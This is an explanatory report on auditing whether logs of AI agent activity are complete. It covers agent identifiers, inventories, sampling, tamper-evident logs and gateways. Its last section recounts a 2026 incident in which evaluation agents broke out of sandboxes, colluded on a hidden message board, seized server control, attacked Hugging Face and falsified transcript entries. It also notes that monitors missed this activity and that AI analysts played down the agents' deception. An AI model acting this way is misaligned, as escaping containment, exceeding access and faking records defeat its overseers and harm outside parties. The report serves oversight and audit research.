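Reconciliation is easier if each agent has its own identifier that outside systems record. In an early proposal, Chan and colleagues suggested attaching an identifier to an agent's outputs, for instance as a header on each request to an outside service. The identifier could show only that an agent was involved, or it could point to a particular agent and an "agent card" that lists its developer, user, tools and permissions. A regulator looking into a scam could then match the identifier on a payment to an agent card and ask the company that runs the agent to investigate.

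They presented identifiers as an option that needed more study, partly because detailed records of an agent's activity may amount to surveillance of its user. They also pointed out two gaps that still matter: there was no method for determining when an agent had created sub-agents, and people can run downloadable models on their own hardware, where no company attaches an identifier or keeps a log.

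*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. The February 2026 draft requires every agent to have a unique identifier that stays the same for as long as that identity exists. One identifier may cover thousands of runs, so an operator still needs a run identifier to match records to individual runs. By September, an IETF working group had adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft, which remains unfinished.

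According to API Evangelist, the draft requires audit records to include the agent's identifier, the person it acts for, the resource it used and a correlation identifier for matching. Zhao and colleagues criticise the required fields for omitting the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. An auditor could use the fields to match an email to a log entry, but could not tell from the entry whether the email went to the right person.

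NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asked for advice on a possible demonstration of how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The request received over 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for a conference talk on the next steps, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

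Software companies have begun to sell inventories of AI agents. In November, Microsoft (2025) announced a registry as a "single source of truth" for an organisation's agents. It covered agents with a Microsoft identity and those that administrators chose to register, and Microsoft promised to add unregistered agents soon. In May, Microsoft (2026) made a broader product, Agent 365, generally available. Its preview features could import lists of agents from Amazon's and Google's clouds and search Windows computers for unregistered agents, starting with OpenClaw, a personal assistant.

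According to a notice that Entra Diff republished, Microsoft retired its older registry pages on 1 May. Organisations that change registries like this should compare the old list with the new one and explain any agent that appears on only one of them. Calling any registry a "single source of truth" is also risky, because it suggests that an agent missing from the list doesn't exist.

A handbook chapter by Agent Axiom, *AI-Native Observability, Inventory Coverage, and Detection-Ready Telemetry* (2026), treats the agent inventory as part of monitoring. Its sample policy requires an inventory that covers at least 95% of agents and traces that cover at least 95%. These thresholds are the author's own. If the second figure is a share of the agents in the inventory, an operator who only just meets both thresholds will observe about 90% of the fleet. Checking the first figure also requires a count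 of all agents from a source other than the inventory.

### Agents that nobody registered

Some unregistered agents send telemetry anyway, and these are the easiest to find. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a program that regularly compares the sources of incoming traces with a registry. When it finds an unknown source, it creates a registry entry marked as pending review and asks an administrator to assign an owner. It also records every search, including those that find nothing, so an auditor can confirm that the searches took place. The program can't find an unregistered agent that sends no traces.

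To find agents missing from the records, an operator can look for their traces on employees' computers. Canale and Soulis compared the evidence that two agents left on a Windows computer. Claude Code left all six kinds they looked for, including installed files, settings and a history folder. A short Python script that called a model and ran commands left only two, a network connection and a command-line process. Tools that search for known products will miss such a script because it is not a product and has no installer. Canale and Soulis say Microsoft's search for local agents has this weakness because it depends on a list of products.

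Searching for agent-like behaviour produces false alarms, because ordinary programs, such as package installers, also hold connections open and run commands. Canale and Soulis therefore built a detector that checks whether the service at the other end of the connection provides AI models. They tested it on 12 synthetic agents and a set of other programs, including some that behaved exactly like agents but contacted a non-AI service. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged all of these lookalikes, while the detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most of the five repetitions. All the tests ran on one computer, and Canale and Soulis say there were too few to rank detectors.

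Timing is a greater problem for the detector, which scans once an hour and found an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three. If scans are independent, eight scans over a working day would probably find such an agent, since the chance that all eight miss it is (2/3)^8, or about 4%. But an agent that runs once for two minutes will usually finish between scans. The detector also misses agents inside a Linux environment on the same computer and those that reach a model through an unlisted intermediary.

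Registering an agent doesn't recover the records of what it did before. The operator should search gateway and tool logs for its earlier activity soon after finding it, before retention rules delete the evidence.

### Checking a random sample of runs

Software can match identifiers for a whole fleet, but a person may have to read a record to confirm that it is usable. Instead of reading every record, auditors can check a random sample and calculate how many unrecorded runs the sample could have missed.

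Let *p* be the share of runs that lack a usable record. In a large fleet, a random sample of *n* runs includes none of them with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the auditors find a usable record for every run in the sample, they get a 95% upper bound on *p* by setting this probability to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. A fleet of 10,000 runs could therefore still include about 100 with no usable record.

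The bound is roughly 3/*n*, so reducing it to 0.1% in a large fleet takes about 3,000 checks. If the auditors find one unrecorded run among 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%. They would have to check 9,500 of 10,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding a single unrecorded one.

Auditors have to draw the sample from an independent list, such as the launcher's, because the telemetry doesn't include runs that sent nothing. Every run on the list must have the same chance of selection. Such a sample is still valid if the missing records are clustered, but sampling 300 runs from one server reveals little about other servers. The auditors must also check that the transcript of each sampled run exists and is usable.

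### Estimating how many agents are on no list

A sample from a list can't show how many agents the list omits. An operator with two lists can estimate the number with capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count fish and other animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a registry lists 800 agents, the model gateway's log shows 500, and 400 appear on both. The registry contains 400 of the gateway's 500 agents, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of the whole fleet, the fleet has 800/0.8 = 1,000 agents. In general, for lists of *n*₁ and *n*₂ agents with *m* in common, the estimated total is

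*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The two lists name 800 + 500 − 400 = 900 different agents, so about 100 of the estimated 1,000 are on neither. Chance alone makes the estimated total uncertain by about 30 in either direction. This total can also serve as the missing denominator in Agent Axiom's measure of inventory coverage, which would be 80% here.

The method assumes that both lists cover the same fleet over the same period and that the operator has correctly matched the agents on them. If 80 of the 400 shared agents have different names on the two lists, only 320 appear to match. The estimate then rises to 1,250 agents, with 270 on neither list, even though the fleet hasn't changed.

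It also assumes that an agent on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. If the registry covers mostly cloud agents and the second list mostly agents on laptops, few will appear on both and the estimate will be too high. For unregistered agents, the estimate is probably more often too low. An employee who doesn't register an agent may also pay for its model with a private account, so the agent is on neither list. If 200 such agents exist in addition to the estimated 1,000, the two lists are the same and the estimate is still 1,000.

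A third list can expose this error. In the example, the estimate implies that about 10% of the fleet is on neither of the first two lists, so if a scan of employees' computers finds 100 agents, about 10 should be new. If 60 are new, the estimate is far too low, at least for agents on those computers.

### What a full match can prove

Neither estimate can show that every agent was recorded. A random sample gives an upper limit on the share of listed runs that could be missing, and capture-recapture gives a total that depends on assumptions about agents nobody has found.

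A full match can prove more, but only about the agents and actions on the reference list. If all 10,000 runs on the launcher's list have usable records, the operator has shown that no run on that list is missing, but the result would be the same if another 50 agents were running on employees' laptops. Disproving a claim is easier, as Zhao and colleagues point out. One action that an agent demonstrably took but that is missing from its log refutes "we log every action", however many other actions match.

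An operator can make the reference list more complete by controlling how agents connect to the outside world. In the 84 runs for which Dai and colleagues had fixed their rules, they confined each agent to a network whose only exit was the logging gateway, and no attempt to connect by another route succeeded. A full match with the gateway's log would cover every outside connection those agents made. An agent started outside the confined network appears in neither record, so the two records can still match perfectly when it is missing.

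## What can a tamper-evident log prove about completeness?

Comparing two records works only if nobody has altered either of them first. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, so it can prove that a set of records is still as complete as it was on a given date, but not that every action was recorded in the first place.

### A chain of three entries

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and in practice any change to the data produces a different value. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it. With made-up hashes of four characters (real ones often have 64), a short log might look like this:

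| Entry | Event | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens a customer's file | none | a41f |
| 2 | Agent emails the file to an outside address | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | Agent closes the task | 7c02 | e95b |

If someone later changes the address in entry 2, the entry's hash will no longer be 7c02. Entry 3 will still contain 7c02, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

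But if someone deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still match, and the shorter log passes the check. A person who controls the whole log can also alter it and recalculate every hash. An auditor can detect both if an outside party holds a copy of e95b, because the shortened or rewritten log no longer contains it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a service that decides which tools an agent may use, therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to a public log or to storage that nobody can overwrite.

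Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, edited or deleted events at ten positions in a chain of 10,000 simulated events. Checking the chain exposed the change at every position except the last event. It exposed all ten changes once the recorder also committed hashes for each batch of events. That result assumes the batch hashes survive. If an intruder controls the machine, an auditor needs a copy of those hashes from elsewhere to notice that the end of the log is missing.

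Entries made since the last hash was sent to an outside party remain unprotected. If the recorder sends a hash after every 100 events and the agents together produce one event a second, up to 100 seconds of entries are unprotected at any time.

The choice of outside party depends on who has to be convinced. Bindschaedler and colleagues think that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service or a public log may suit organisations that agree on one in advance. For parties with no such agreement, they recommend a public blockchain, which is a ledger maintained by many independent computers. If the operator keeps the only copy on its own systems, outsiders still have to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

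### Merkle trees and Certificate Transparency

To check one entry against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor needs every entry after it. A Merkle tree makes the check much cheaper. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. With seven entries, the tree looks like this:

```
            root
          /      \
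        k          l
       / \        / \
      g   h      i   j
     / \ / \    / \  |
    1  2 3  4  5   6 7
```

To prove that entry 4 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor an inclusion proof, which consists of the hash of entry 3 and the hashes g and l. The auditor hashes entry 4 and combines the result with the hash of entry 3 to get h. Combining g with h gives k, and combining k with l should give the root that the auditor already holds. In a log of 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof needs at most 14 hashes, and the auditor doesn't have to see any other entry.

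A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. When this log had four entries, its root was k. An auditor who saved k needs only l to calculate the new root. If the result matches the log's current root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order.

In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling use both proofs for public logs of the certificates that browsers rely on to confirm a website's identity. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. A dishonest log could still show different versions to different people, and each version would pass the checks on its own. Laurie and colleagues therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Auditors can detect conflicting versions by comparing the roots they received.

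Neither proof forces anyone to submit a certificate. Laurie and colleagues expect browsers to reject certificates that are not in a log, which gives people a reason to submit them. An unlogged certificate may still exist, but a browser that enforces this rule won't accept it. The equivalent for agents would be a tool that refuses any request without proof that the request is in a log.

### What the proofs leave open

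These methods detect changes to an entry after someone has committed its hash. They cannot detect an event that nobody submitted, or an entry that was already false when its hash was committed.

| What happened to the record | Hash chain alone | Chain or tree with a hash held outside |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed an early entry and nothing else | Detectable | Detectable |
| Someone changed an entry and recalculated all later hashes | Not detectable | Detectable |
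| Someone deleted the last entries | Not detectable | Detectable if the outside hash covers them |
| The software wrote a false entry | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Nobody recorded the action | Not detectable | Not detectable |

The last two rows explain why all 28 false records passed the hash-chain check in Dai and colleagues' test. Zhao and colleagues extend their proof about omitted actions to logs with outside checkpoints, which cover only what the agent submitted. They also note that the IETF's draft on agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records, but none of its required fields would reveal an unrecorded event.

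### Recording at a gateway

An operator can narrow this gap by changing who writes the log. Instead of the agent's own software, a gateway or tool server makes the record, and every action has to pass through it:

1. The agent asks the gateway to perform an action, such as sending an email.
2. The gateway adds the request to a log that the agent has no permission to change.
3. The gateway performs the action with a credential that the agent doesn't hold.
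4. The gateway adds the result to the log.

Logging each request before forwarding it protects against losing the record in a crash, as it does for a launcher's start events. The gateway should also refuse requests when it can't write to its log. A full disk can then stop the whole fleet, so some operators will reasonably apply this rule only to consequential actions.

Approvals also need to be checked against a separate log. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, an agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email in the chat window. The firm's policy requires an approval issued by a separate authorization server, and that server's log contains none. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy, even if the agent's log passes verification.

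Zhang (2026) built a gateway for agents on personal computers, described in *Right to History*. Every action goes through a small trusted program that checks the agent's permissions and writes to a Merkle tree. The agent can't alter entries, but a person with full control of the computer can stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. Zhang excludes this case from the system's guarantees.

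A gateway also misses actions that take another route, such as requests from an agent with its own credential for a service. Confining agents to a network with one exit, as Dai and colleagues did, closes most of these routes for the agents inside.

The gateway's log can also be too coarse. If an agent asks the gateway to run a script that changes 500 files, the log may contain a single entry that is complete and accurate but doesn't list the files. An operator who wants those changes on record also has to log them at the operating system level.

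### Receipts signed by tools

A signed receipt is a statement that a particular call took place, with a digital signature that the agent cannot produce. Its value depends mainly on who holds the signing key.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the program that runs the agent's tools holds the signing key. It signs a receipt for every call, with details such as the number of results, then compares the receipts with what the model tells the user. In 1,800 constructed scenarios, this comparison caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts. An orchestrator could use the same check before it reports that a sub-agent's tests passed.

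These receipts are less useful to an outside auditor because the signing method uses the same secret key to create and check signatures. The operator could therefore create a false receipt that passes the check.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) gives the signing key to the service that the agent calls. When an agent asks a payment service to send money, the service writes a receipt with the time, the outcome and hashes of the request and response. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public log. The owner can later collect the receipts and compare them with the operator's records. An operator who controls the agent can't forge a receipt without the service's key.

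Figuera acknowledges that an agent that calls no participating service produces no receipts, and that a service could collude with the operator. Services also have little reason to take part, and none does as of 2026. The paper compares seven similar systems and concludes that none has the receiving service sign. That conclusion seems too strict, because the paper also describes one of the seven, Signet, as having the tool server sign its responses with its own key.

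An owner who searches a public log of genuine receipts may still get an incomplete set. If 20 receipts match the search and the log's operator returns only 10, all 10 pass every check. Figuera suggests three remedies: the operator could sign a statement that the answer is complete, the owner could download the whole log, or services could publish to several independent logs.

### Attesting to the gateway's software

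An outsider who relies on a gateway's log needs to know that the operator didn't modify the gateway. Hardware-backed attestation can provide evidence of this. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a hash of the code they loaded. The outsider compares that hash with the hash of a published version experts have inspected.

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose this for the gateway that carries agents' tool calls. The outsider would then trust the processor and the published code instead of the operator's word that recording was on. Someone could still steal an attestation key or find a weakness outside the protected area. Both they and Zhang leave the idea to future work.

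Attestation shows which code ran in the gateway, but not that every action went through the gateway. Keeping the only credentials for important tools inside the protected area would help, because a request sent by another route would then fail.

### What the proposals cost

Four of the proposals come with measurements:

| Proposal | Who writes the record | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | A recorder that intercepts tool calls | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event |
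| Figuera | The service that the agent calls | 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, 0.28 to check it |
| Zhang | A trusted program on the user's computer | Under 1.3 milliseconds per action |
| Basu | The program that runs the tools | Under 15 milliseconds per response |

All but the last figure are medians. They come from prototypes and mostly artificial workloads, and Figuera's figures exclude the time needed to reach a public log over the network. Each is still small compared with a model call that takes several seconds. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' test, plain logging already took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, so the protection itself added less than the table shows.

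They also estimate that recording a hash on a low-cost blockchain network after every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. A fleet that produces 10 million events a day would pay about $230 a day on the cheaper network and store about 5 GB of data a day.

Other recent proposals are relevant here mainly for their designs. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of a whole agent session with a signature and a trusted timestamp, and adds a Merkle log. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) adds hashes to OpenTelemetry traces to produce evidence for regulators.

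*Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) puts a wrapper between the agent and its tools that signs a receipt for each call. It claims that "an agent cannot perform an undetected operation", which is true only if the agent cannot bypass the wrapper.

### Is the cryptography worth adding?

Cryptography can be criticised for adding overhead and complexity without recording any missing actions. The overhead is a weak objection to hashes and signatures, but a much stronger one to zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a model ran as claimed without anyone repeating the computation. Basu reports that one such system needs minutes per query, and notes that a model can run correctly and still produce a false statement.

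The other half is right. An operator whose agents run without telemetry should add it before sealing the log, because sealing would only preserve the log's gaps.

Defenders can reply that the seal is for people who have no reason to trust the operator, such as a customer or regulator after an accident. Reading the records carefully is not a reliable substitute. When Dai and colleagues altered copies of agents' records, one model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, judging in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

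This reply is persuasive where outsiders need to rely on the records and can obtain them. An auditor can use a lodged hash to verify a transcript but not to recover one that the operator has deleted, so the auditor also needs a right of access and a copy stored elsewhere.

Tamper evidence can also help with completeness if the operator uses it to protect the list of runs that should have transcripts. Suppose a launcher adds 1,000 runs to a log as they start, and an outside party holds the latest hash. If 64 of those runs leave no transcript, nobody can later cut the list to 936 without detection and claim full coverage. The operator has to set this up before the runs start, because a hash can't be used to detect entries deleted before it was made.

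## How complete were the records of the July 2026 Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one particular vulnerability. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how OpenAI's software would score their work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model drove most of the activity.

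Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated in their final analysis that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of these agents' activity on the board. Most of the evidence existed, but OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until a week after it had ended, and the investigators didn't have a nearly complete set of transcripts until mid-August.

### What OpenAI's monitoring noticed

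The agents communicated through Artifactory, a server OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces this behaviour back to the spring and lists several occasions when its staff or software detected part of it.

| Date | What agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left messages for each other on Artifactory and used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
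| 26 to 27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | A security tool flagged a scan of the network |
| 4 to 5 July | Used Artifactory so heavily that it failed | An alert led responders to the unauthorised changes |
| 8 to 13 July | Set up a new board, reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face | No detection before 19 July |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure | A security tool flagged unusual activity by Artifactory's accounts |

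The alert of 27 June was the best chance to stop the agents. Responders linked the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. When Artifactory failed a week later, OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes the agents had used. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how important the message board was. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

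The alerts in June and July came from side effects, such as a network scan or a server failure. None came from the agents' transcripts, where many agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

OpenAI also learned of the attack from Hugging Face before it knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker by comparing their records.

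### Why nobody was reading the agents' reasoning

OpenAI already had a system that might have caught the plans. Its monitors check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts, for signs of misconduct such as deception or sabotage. OpenAI says this monitoring historically focused on its employees' use of coding agents rather than on research workloads, which include training and evaluation.

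OpenAI presents this as a matter of history and doesn't defend it as a choice. It probably reasoned that a coding agent works on the company's real systems, whereas an agent in an evaluation can't leave its sandbox. If so, the monitoring was adequate only if the sandbox held, and both failed together. OpenAI had also switched off some other safeguards for these evaluations to measure the most that the models could do, so the agents with the fewest restrictions also had the least monitoring of their reasoning.

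According to OpenAI, the monitoring it had in place by late August would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents were so explicit, but OpenAI had expanded that monitoring after studying this incident. A page also might not have stopped the agents, since in June the on-call staff knew about the message board and let the evaluation run.

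### Tracing messages back to transcripts

On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood were assessing the models' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first visit, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. They needed to know how much of the attack this set left out.

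They couldn't learn this from the transcripts, so they used the message board as an independent record. Artifactory stored each message when an agent posted it, whatever later happened to that agent's transcript. The check had four steps:

1. OpenAI copied the part of Artifactory that held the board, which had about 20 million entries. Some 1.2 million began with "zz", the prefix that agents used to mark their messages.
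2. METR grouped these entries into messages. Most of them were fragments of files that agents had cut up to fit the board's length limit. This left about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.
3. It drew 100 of the other messages at random.
4. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one.

Of the 100 messages in the first sample, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. METR found the agent that wrote the message in only 3 of those 15 cases. OpenAI then searched the same transcripts more closely and found 6. It also repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, which it narrowed to about 300 that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of these and estimated the true share at roughly 30%, because its search had missed some matches.

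For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a much simpler rule. They were the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July, from either of the two models involved, that contained the start of the board's address. Together with the earlier set, this made about 1,300. METR drew a new sample of 100 messages, and this time the search found the exact action behind 93 of them. METR believes that it also found the agent behind six more, though not the action. (The rows of its results table add up to 101, apparently because one message from a background script appears twice.)

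| Transcripts | Sample | Traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 285, METR's search | 15 attack messages | 3 to an agent | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| About 285, OpenAI's closer search | The same 15 | 6 to an agent | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| About 285, OpenAI's larger test | About 300 attack messages | About 75 to an agent | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300, METR's search | 100 messages of any kind | 93 to an action | 93% | 86% to 97% |
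| About 1,300, METR's search | The same 100 | 99 to an agent | 99% | 95% to nearly 100% |

The intervals were calculated from the published counts with the standard exact method for proportions. They account only for chance in which messages were sampled, not for a poor search. The first two rows use the same 15 messages and transcripts, yet the second search found twice as many authors. A failed search looks the same as a missing transcript, so this way of measuring coverage tends to underestimate it.

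The first set of transcripts made up about 22% of the final set and accounted for roughly 25% to 30% of the attack messages. Searching for signs of the intrusion had therefore worked only a little better than picking transcripts at random. The simple rule worked much better, probably because every agent that used the board had to use its address, while agents contributed to the attack in different ways.

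METR concludes that the agents in its final set wrote well over 95% of the messages on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity there. Those are reasonable best estimates, but the sample by itself doesn't rule out figures as low as 95% and 86%. If 7% of the 63,000 messages have no recorded action, that is about 4,400 messages, though the sample is consistent with anything from about 1,800 to 8,800.

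The share of messages from agents outside the set also doesn't determine how many such agents there were. If that share was 1%, or 630 messages, they could have come from about a dozen agents that each wrote the board's average of about 50, or from several hundred that each wrote one or two.

### Why the search has to start from the board

METR could not have found a missing transcript by taking each message in the transcripts and looking for it on the board, because an agent with no transcript would have given METR no messages to look for.

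METR built one list of messages from the transcripts because it needed the context to tell what each message was about. A model picked out the most important messages that agents had read or written, which produced a list of about 110,000. This is over 50% more than METR counted on the board. METR thinks that some are duplicates and that more are messages that agents tried and failed to post, for example because they were too long. A failed post can look much like a successful one in a transcript, and only the board shows which messages were posted.

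The board isn't a perfect reference either, because the agents could have tampered with it. They obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory on 13 July and had broken into the cluster that ran it by 19 July. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed, and it considers a significant change unlikely. However, it had no transcripts from after 13 July, when deleting messages would have been easiest. A deleted message can't appear in a sample, so any deletions would make the transcripts look more complete than they were.

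### Activity outside both records

Agents also left messages in parts of Artifactory outside the main board, including an earlier board that was active about five hours before it. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory. METR's understanding is consistent with this, though METR didn't check carefully. The transcripts may well cover the rest, because the same agents probably wrote much of it. If they covered none of it, 93% coverage of the main board would amount to about 88% of all unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory.

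Agents also passed files to each other through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. METR thinks these routes carried only a small minority of the traffic. It bases this on scans of the transcripts it had, so it could easily have missed a group of agents that used only these routes and not the board.

The sample of messages can't show whether the final set includes every agent that read the board and joined the attack without posting. Such an agent would be in the set if its transcript contained the board's address. METR's analysis covers only agents that used the board, so its figure of 700 attackers doesn't count any agent that attacked Hugging Face independently. The analysis largely didn't cover the tens of thousands of other agents in the evaluation.

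The estimate also applies only to one week. OpenAI set the investigation period at 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The first message boards in May and the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July were out of scope, and METR has no coverage figure for either.

### Gaps inside the transcripts

Most of the 1,300 transcripts seem to lack a small part of the agent's activity. One cause was container resets, which returned an agent's computing environment and memory to an earlier state. A reset wiped the recent part of the transcript but left the agent's messages on the board. Two of the sampled messages came from an agent that had been reset in this way. In its later reasoning, the agent mentioned messages it had written but didn't remember.

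METR estimates that resets erased 3% to 4% of these agents' activity after they had found the board. It measured the resets it could time with some confidence and assumed the others were similar, which gave 7.5%. It then lowered the figure for reasons that OpenAI redacted, so readers can't check the adjustment. Two of the 100 sampled messages fell in a period lost to a reset, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 7% and so supports the estimate only weakly.

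The agents wanted to understand the resets too. One of them set up a heartbeat, a background process that posted regular updates to the board, so that the other agents could tell when a reset had happened by when the updates stopped.

Other transcripts end too early. The search attributed three sampled messages to agents whose transcripts had stopped 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours before the messages appeared. METR doesn't know how many transcripts have this problem.

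The transcripts also lacked the time of each action, giving only approximate start and end times for the whole run. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. METR found places where an agent had seen the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. It tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them from their neighbours. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the real time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster together, so the test gives little evidence of how accurate the estimates are over long stretches without one. This uncertainty matters most when trying to establish which agent did something first.

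### False entries and two claims about them

METR also found that over 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries, which agents had made as experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see.

METR's figure covers only the transcripts it received, and it is probably a little low, because the automated search behind it missed at least one known case. All the false entries METR found were obvious tests. It found no case in which an agent managed to change an entry after the software had recorded it, though it can't rule this out.

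OpenAI's statement covers only the logs that graders and monitors read, and only attempts that OpenAI noticed. For the ExploitGym grader, the statement is easy to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts. The agents believed that a model would read their transcripts to check how they had found their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. If monitors read the kind of transcript that METR received, they could have seen false commands and results. OpenAI doesn't identify the log, so its statement isn't good evidence that the transcripts were accurate. A tamper-evident log would not have exposed the false entries, because they were already false when they were recorded.

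### AI agents as log analysts

METR relied on AI agents for most of its reading. Most transcripts ran to many millions of tokens. If each had five million, the full set would total 6.5 billion tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 160 years to read it. By the third visit, OpenAI let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, enough for models to read a set that size in about 16 minutes.

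The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, and they often managed teams of sub-agents. They made serious mistakes:

- One omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
- Another described differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.
- An early search for deception failed to pick up the falsified entries, which METR found later by following up on its results.
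- One summarised an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's private software under an innocent description, without making clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying.

The last mistake is the most troubling because it was systematic. METR found that its analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which would make the incident look more innocent than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack and produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the larger set. METR saw no sign that its analysts were lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

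METR believes a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but says it could not have done the investigation without AI. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis from several of the twelve searches they ran across the full set.

The coverage estimate depends on the same analysts, since one of them traced the 100 messages. It is probably among the more reliable results, because when an analyst claims to have found the action that wrote a message, a person can open the transcript at that point and compare the text. The six messages traced only to an agent are less certain, because some of those matches rest on clues such as names and content. Claims about motives or about how common a behaviour was are even harder to check. These include METR's figure of 700 attackers, which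 comes from a model's classification of each transcript.

### How much access the investigators had

Calls for an outside account began before METR arrived. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that AI executives were asking for more details by 24 July. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study.

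METR's investigation only partly met this demand, and METR disclosed its limits. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. OpenAI assured them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no evidence to the contrary. They couldn't run the internal research model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

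METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also admits that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

OpenAI was the company under investigation, and it chose the dates and supplied all the evidence, which is a fair reason for scepticism. The best answer is that the message sample let METR test what it had received. On 3 August METR had asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if the report could describe the gaps, and OpenAI accepted. OpenAI invited the investigators back for the larger set only after METR's sample, and then OpenAI's own, had shown that most of the attack was missing. METR learned of the successful falsifications on that last visit. Without the sample, METR would probably have published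 a report based on less than a third of the attack messages.

METR couldn't rule out selective disclosure with this test, because OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board. Ruling it out would require a record from someone else, such as Hugging Face's own logs of the attack.

METR also didn't examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and it hadn't seen OpenAI's technical report before publication. The account of what monitoring detected between May and July therefore relies only on OpenAI's own statements.

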